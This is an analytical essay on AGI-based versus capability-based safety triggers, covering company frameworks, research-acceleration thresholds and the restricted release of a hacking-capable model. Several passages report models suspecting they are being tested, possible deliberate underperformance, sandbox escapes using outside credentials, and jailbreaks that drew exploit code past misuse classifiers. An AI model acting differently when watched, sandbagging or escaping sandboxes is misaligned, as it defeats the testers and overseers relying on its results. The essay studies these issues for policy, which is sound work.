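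Altman did not explicitly withdraw the promise. The charter, which still included the promise, was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, the same month OpenAI named the five new principles as the guide to its work. In those principles, Altman committed to being transparent about when, how and why they change, but he did not explain why the promise was missing. The promise may still formally stand, but by late 2026 there was little reason to expect OpenAI to act on it.

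### Triggers on a continuum

OpenAI has also argued that reaching AGI will not be a distinct event. In the same 2023 post, it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, argues that if progress is continuous, a developer should release each system, learn from how people use it and apply the lessons to the next. It says that if AGI were instead to arrive suddenly, developers could only practise for that moment and treat weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

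Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he argued that the model's staged release was already gradual and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what they knew then. If he is right, a developer can hold a system back for a while and still learn from releasing it.

A continuum does not rule out a trigger. Driving licences have a weight limit even though weight is continuous. Even if risk rises smoothly, there can be a definite point at which a particular safeguard becomes worthwhile. Suppose the safeguard costs *C* and prevents a fraction *f* of the expected harm *H*. It is worth adopting when

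*fH* > *C*, or equivalently *H* > *C*/*f*.

A safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents 80 percent of the harm is worth adopting once the expected harm exceeds $62.5 million. Other safeguards will have different thresholds, and a system just below the AGI line would be almost as dangerous as one just above it. These are reasons to have several triggers instead of tying every precaution to AGI.

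If AI ability rises steadily but a company releases one major model a year, its customers still get a year's progress at once. Lessons from the previous model may then be a poor guide to the new one.

OpenAI's own plans allow for triggers. If a model's risks become unacceptable even given its benefits, the company may limit it to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangers. In 2023, OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. It has since asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can repeatedly improve themselves (recursive self-improvement). In November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin,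 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Using one label for money and safety

Under the contract, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. If a safety rule had also restricted the release of OpenAI's best model once it declared AGI, the company might have preferred to delay the declaration. Microsoft already had reasons to want no declaration, so both companies could have benefited from not classifying a dangerous system as AGI.

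OpenAI and Microsoft could also have removed the safety trigger in a private negotiation. If a law had relied on the contract's definition and expert panel, the April amendment, which resulted from a dispute over selling through Amazon, might have left regulators without either. A legislature would therefore need its own definition and decision-maker, even if a commercial contract already used the same term.

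The definition would also have to be public and fixed in advance. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. Leaving the definition open does little harm when the milestone is a research goal. But if a duty depended on the milestone, the developer could wait to see what its system could do, then choose a definition the system didn't meet.

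Courts cannot always settle such questions afterwards. In 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, in part by abandoning its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI and told jurors that the case was not technical. She could do so because the dispute was about broken promises. If a developer's duty began only at AGI, a court enforcing it would have to decide whether the system was AGI.

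## Capability thresholds in the AI companies' safety frameworks

Companies can set safety rules for advanced AI without deciding what counts as AGI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The thresholds for automating AI research come closest to describing early AGI, since a system that could replace a company's researchers would have to plan, write code, run experiments and judge the results with little help.

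Each company decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, consider this fast but object that no independent party verifies the decision. They think statutory thresholds have more authority but are slow and coarse, and they would prefer that an independent body decide.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. All but the last of the judgments below concern Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the versions of Anthropic's strongest public models that it offers to approved users with looser safeguards. The last concerns the company's research as a whole.

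| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | What Anthropic plans to do | Latest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Misuse filters, access controls, attempts to break its own safeguards, security controls | Crossed (Mythos 5.1, September 2026) |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection | Not crossed (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) |
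| Sabotage in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, using the access and trust that people have given it | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | Risk rated low (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) |
| Automated research | Replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically accelerate their work | Log and monitor all critical AI development, research stronger security, test alignment, publish findings with outside review | Crossed, based on expected progress (November 2026) |

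Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes considerable judgment, as the evidence on novel weapons shows. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work unaided, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but wanted to know what score would have meant that it had.

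The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. A model that answers customers' questions might not meet it, but the same model would if it helped train its successor and analysed the evidence about that successor's safety. This partly answers Goertzel's objection that harm comes from what a system can access. It also means that a company can stay below the threshold by withholding that access.

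Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company should respond. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve.

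Anthropic must submit a risk report to outside review only if it has crossed the research threshold and has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, but they cannot block a release.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

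Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even a hostile government's experts or the developer's own employees, including its chief executive, could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

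Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it does not. Neither is likely in a close race between companies that keep their plans secret. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances. Its worry about less careful developers taking the lead is reasonable, but crossing a threshold no longer obliges it to stop.

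### When AI research counts as automated

Anthropic's models can cross its research threshold through replacement or acceleration. They meet the replacement condition if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify.

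For progress to count as acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research rather than from hiring or extra computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less than that, because research also depends on other inputs, such as the computing power available for experiments.

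Anthropic compares the rate of research progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose its fastest progress without AI was 10 points a year on some index, and that progress without AI would now have slowed to 6. If AI raises the rate to 13, research is moving more than twice as fast as it would have without AI, but only 1.3 times as fast as the old record, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold.

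Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress may continue at a steady pace. Excluding that case makes sense for a measure of acceleration, but a company in this position would depend on AI for over half of its progress and might understand less and less about how its newest models were developed. Those are good reasons for monitoring even if progress is not speeding up.

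A lower threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, came closer to early AGI. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy replaced the old thresholds. The sabotage threshold covers some of the same risks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured research thresholds with lighter requirements. A regulator looking for a category of early AGI would probably want one of these additional thresholds.

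METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation (METR, 2026). It criticised Anthropic's employee survey for counting a missing answer as a "no", and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds for much the same concern. This section refers to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

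| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Lower research threshold | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates |
| Higher research threshold | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |
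| What follows | Stronger security at the lower threshold; at the higher one, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |

Both frameworks also have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, which call for safeguards against misuse before release.

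The research thresholds differ enough that a company could be far past one and well short of another. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If the employees are even roughly right, Anthropic would be far past OpenAI's lower threshold. It would be well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's higher threshold, and right at the edge of Anthropic's own.

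### How Anthropic crossed the research threshold

Anthropic announced in a filing with US regulators for its planned share sale that it had crossed the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the filing. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

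The decision followed several estimates that put the acceleration just below a factor of 2. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators suggested it was below 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

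METR estimated the factor at 1.9 in its November investigation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. Anthropic estimated it at 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model. In the card, which is dated the day before the filing, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

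As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz disagrees with the judgment on Mythos 5.2, arguing that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a factor of 2 when its own interval included it. He also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below the threshold, since METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research. This is speculation, and weakening one public model would do little to slow research that relied on stronger internal ones.

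Mowshowitz has the better argument about the numbers, because an estimate of 1.88 with an interval that wide is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2. But METR also judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's research, so the model's status depended entirely on acceleration. A company's rate of progress depends on the company and its many internal models, so it is hard to attribute to any one model. A release rule based on acceleration would have to specify which of the company's models need safeguards.

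Anthropic had a good reason to act on expectations. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind the new models is over, so a company that waits for proof will always respond late. But outsiders have little to check, because the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. METR also reports that redactions kept it from discussing some of the company's forecasts in public.

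The practical consequences of meeting the threshold are also unclear. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating them and would report further. Its main plan is an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. If Anthropic carries out this plan, the system would be a real safeguard for internal deployment, which release rules usually do not cover.

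### Ruling out a threshold

A company needs a rule for what to do when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can require safeguards only once someone has shown that the model has crossed the threshold, or require them unless someone has shown that it has not. The same inconclusive test result would require safeguards only under the second rule.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 took the more cautious approach, allowing the company to release a model with standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID.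 Although Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, it applied the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later.

Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete objected that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 fully, including early-warning tests, before it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that it had since revised the policy and had published thresholds for ASL-4. But it had not published the warning tests. This is a serious omission because outsiders cannot tell how far to trust a company's claim to have ruled out a threshold unless the company has said in advance which results would prevent it from doing so.

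Uncertainty counts for less under Anthropic's current policy than under its 2025 approach, which treated it as a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic now treats the research threshold as crossed if "we determine" that one of the conditions holds, so a model can remain below the threshold when the judgment is uncertain, as Mythos 5.2 did. Parts of the current wording are still cautious, since Anthropic need only expect acceleration and find a large role for automation plausible.

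How much doubt should trigger precautions depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that missing a crossing costs 20 times as much as applying a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed, the expected cost of doing nothing is 20*p*, and the expected cost of an unnecessary safeguard is 1 − *p*. Precautions pay when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/21, which is about 5 percent.

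This calculation assumes that the safeguard prevents all the harm. If it prevented only half, precautions would be worthwhile when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The calculation also assumes that a needed safeguard imposes no burden, and it ignores the option of postponing the release for a week to run better tests. Most importantly, it assumes that someone can honestly estimate both the probability and the ratio of losses.

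Unnecessary safeguards cause the developer delays and lost sales, but most of the harm from a missed crossing could fall on other people. If the developer bore only a tenth of that harm, its own ratio of harm from a missed crossing to losses from unnecessary safeguards would be 2 instead of 20, and precautions would be worthwhile for it only if the probability of a crossing were above one in three. The developer and the public could therefore agree on the probability and still want different decisions, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

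Anthropic, for example, recalculated the acceleration 100 times to test how certain its Mythos 5.2 estimate was, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. If this meant a 32 percent chance that the model had crossed the threshold, precautions would be worthwhile whenever missing a crossing was more than about 2.1 times as harmful as adding an unnecessary safeguard. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm in the earlier example would still narrowly decide against precautions. The threshold has other conditions, so the real probability may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to fall below 5 percent.

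### How precise the thresholds are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. The criteria came largely from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got credit, for instance, for stating how much risk it would accept, setting measurable signs that risk was rising, and specifying how well its safeguards must then work.

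Anthropic had the highest score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of measuring AI risks does not fully explain the low scores. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

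Vague wording makes it hard to hold a company to its framework. In California, large developers can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to act when a risk becomes "unacceptable," without naming a test and a score, can nearly always argue that the risk has not reached that point.

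The grades measure what companies wrote down, not how carefully they act. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Anthropic's research threshold is now defined numerically, as a doubling, but the company keeps most of its discretion because it still chooses the index, the baseline and the forecasts. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording in both April and July.

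Anthropic's 2023 policy named specific tests in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a broader requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a fair reason to update tests between models, but a company could still set the test and the passing score for each model before it sees the results.

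### Models that suspect a test

Even a precise threshold depends on the quality of its tests, and the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

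A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, and either result would look reassuring. The 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 did either, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. But good behaviour during tests cannot settle whether it did.

If testers run 1,000 cases and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent, provided every case is informative. If the model suspects a test in 960 cases and those cases provide no information, only 40 remain, and the testers can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent. This is the worst case, since the other 960 cases probably provide some information, but running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to make up for the missing information.

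Anthropic's tests of more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios illustrate the problem. A model could solve most of them only by escaping from a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement could come from the newer model's suspicion, but that is unlikely to explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3 percent, while voicing suspicion less often.

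Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also uses outside testing, records of how its employees use the model, monitoring during training and attempts to interpret the model's internal workings. Records of ordinary work are especially valuable because such work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The research threshold has a similar advantage because a company can observe how quickly its projects advance. However, Anthropic measures its rate of progress partly through benchmark scores, so a model that deliberately scored badly would make the acceleration look smaller.

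### Specific abilities or general ability?

The best argument for thresholds on specific abilities is that a dangerous ability can arrive before AGI under any definition, because an attack may need only a few of the many abilities that AGI requires. If AGI requires every skill the attack needs, the danger cannot arrive later than AGI, and it will arrive earlier if any other ability AGI requires takes longer to develop. The danger can arrive after AGI only if the definition leaves out a skill the attack needs, or if the attack needs skill beyond the human level.

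In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged the model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers at AI research. A rule that required safeguards only for systems that could match those researchers would have allowed Anthropic to release the model without any.

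A trigger based on AGI would also be hard to plan for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, although the milestones sound similar. The report recommends basing safety measures on new capabilities and whether they change existing risks, for instance by giving hackers an advantage over defenders.

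Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is distant. Their examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems doing more than half of AI research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, each project would take half the time. The second trigger is therefore close to Anthropic's doubling, although faster projects do not always speed up progress by the same amount.

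Specific thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Companies also disagree about which known risks need thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic now judges models against separate cyber tiers, but it would not have identified Mythos Preview as a model to hold back using the policy's list alone.

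A general trigger can cover a model whose dangers nobody has listed, which is part of the appeal of OpenAI's later proposal to base limits on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's research threshold also covers unlisted dangers to some extent. The company treats automated AI research as a danger partly because it could make all the other listed threats, "and more", develop very quickly. But a developer cannot use a general score to decide whether to filter questions about viruses, restrict access to hacking tools or watch for sabotage.

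Toh and Jain combine the two approaches. They would rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then put it in the highest tier that any one of these indicates. This rule prevents several low ratings from masking a dangerous strength, as they could in an average. But it would also restrict some harmless systems, since one high rating is enough to put a system in a high tier.

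Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a general measure of progress only to decide when to test, and chose safeguards based on the results for specific abilities. The company had to repeat its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. A regulator could adopt the same arrangement and have independent testers conduct an open-ended search for unlisted dangers in each round.

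## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general use. Hacking was not among the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic did not claim that the model was AGI. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought it probably wasn't, and called the question a red herring because AI can cause harm without being AGI.

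### The evidence of hacking ability

To attack software, a hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the software or take control of the computer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as better at both than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

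*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exploits worried Anthropic most. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that the company attributed the skill to general improvements in the model. A developer that only wants a better programming assistant may therefore also make its model better at hacking, and will learn this only by testing for it.

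The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up from earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Access under Project Glasswing

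Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part. Participants could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, and to simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish its own findings within 90 days.

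In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It chose organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if compromised. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

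Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders a head start. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and hoped its partners would repair their software before then. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them now took longer than finding them.

This arrangement gives a company considerable power over other people's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had access even after the expansion. A small hospital outside the scheme could face the same attackers as those organisations without having the tools they use.

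### Epoch AI's review

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence, treating writing exploits separately from finding flaws.

To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

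Epoch found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Many of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored close to the maximum. A release rule based on benchmarks could go wrong in the same ways. It would have to require tests of the version people will use, and regulators would have to replace each test before the best models reached its maximum score.

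The evidence on finding flaws was weaker because no sufficiently difficult benchmark existed. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it, or 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and an older model might have produced the May increase if the organisations had used it to search 3.6 times as much.

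Other evidence suggested that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the project's earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both save human effort and come partly from the model's skill with exploits, which lets it check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

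The review supports Anthropic's caution, though on narrower grounds than the company gave. Epoch thought that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. The seven-month estimate is also a rough guide to how long a restriction could help. On the earlier trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have appeared in about November 2026.

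### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic offered a model of the same class to the public well before November. On June 2, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. On June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and described its safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had previously considered all existing safeguards insufficient. The new judgement may have been sound, since Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, and outside testers had examined the result. But the company reversed its public position in a week without needing outside approval.

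Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched that day for Glasswing partners. The main difference is that Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic removed the restrictions on hacking for Glasswing partners.

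Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so someone who gets slightly past them should reach only low-risk material. The company worried more about a universal jailbreak, which would get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful tasks. Participants in a public bug bounty found none in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

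Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could do everything described in Amazon's report.

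That is a strong objection, because blocking help that people can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. But the episode also showed a drawback of selling one model as two products. Approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 because of a suspected fault in the public product's safeguards, even though Anthropic had removed those safeguards for them.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless programming requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A 99 percent success rate is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts is

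1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

Anthropic thinks the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. The calculation still helps explain why Anthropic requires most customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. A hundred suspicious requests are much easier to notice than one, but only if someone can look at them together.

### One model in several classes

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos when it updated them in September. Anthropic kept it again in the November update. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. By then there were several ways to get access, including the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

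| Form of access | Who can have it | Security work it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | The public | Everyday secure programming; a weaker model answers high-risk requests | Misuse classifiers, usually 30-day data retention |
| Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security | Business customers on the Enterprise plan | Scanning code for flaws and tracking repairs | No need to join the verification scheme |
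| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity check, description of the work, basic account security |
| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission | Writing exploits, simulating attacks | Evidence of past work, background checks, at most 75 users |
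| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised tests | Review with the US government, at most 25 users |

Life scientists apply through a separate scheme. Every tier of the security scheme prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

The underlying model is therefore in both a public class and a restricted class. A law that classified models by ability alone would have to treat every row of the table alike, so it would either deny the public a useful product or let anyone use the model to write exploits. A better rule would classify each combination of model, safeguards and users, and require a new decision when any of them changed.

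The safeguards can change considerably between versions. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic considered the newer version's safeguards just as robust. A regulator could not verify that from the number of blocks alone. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 400. Those 400 could include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them, so the regulator would need to test the new classifiers on requests already known to be dangerous.

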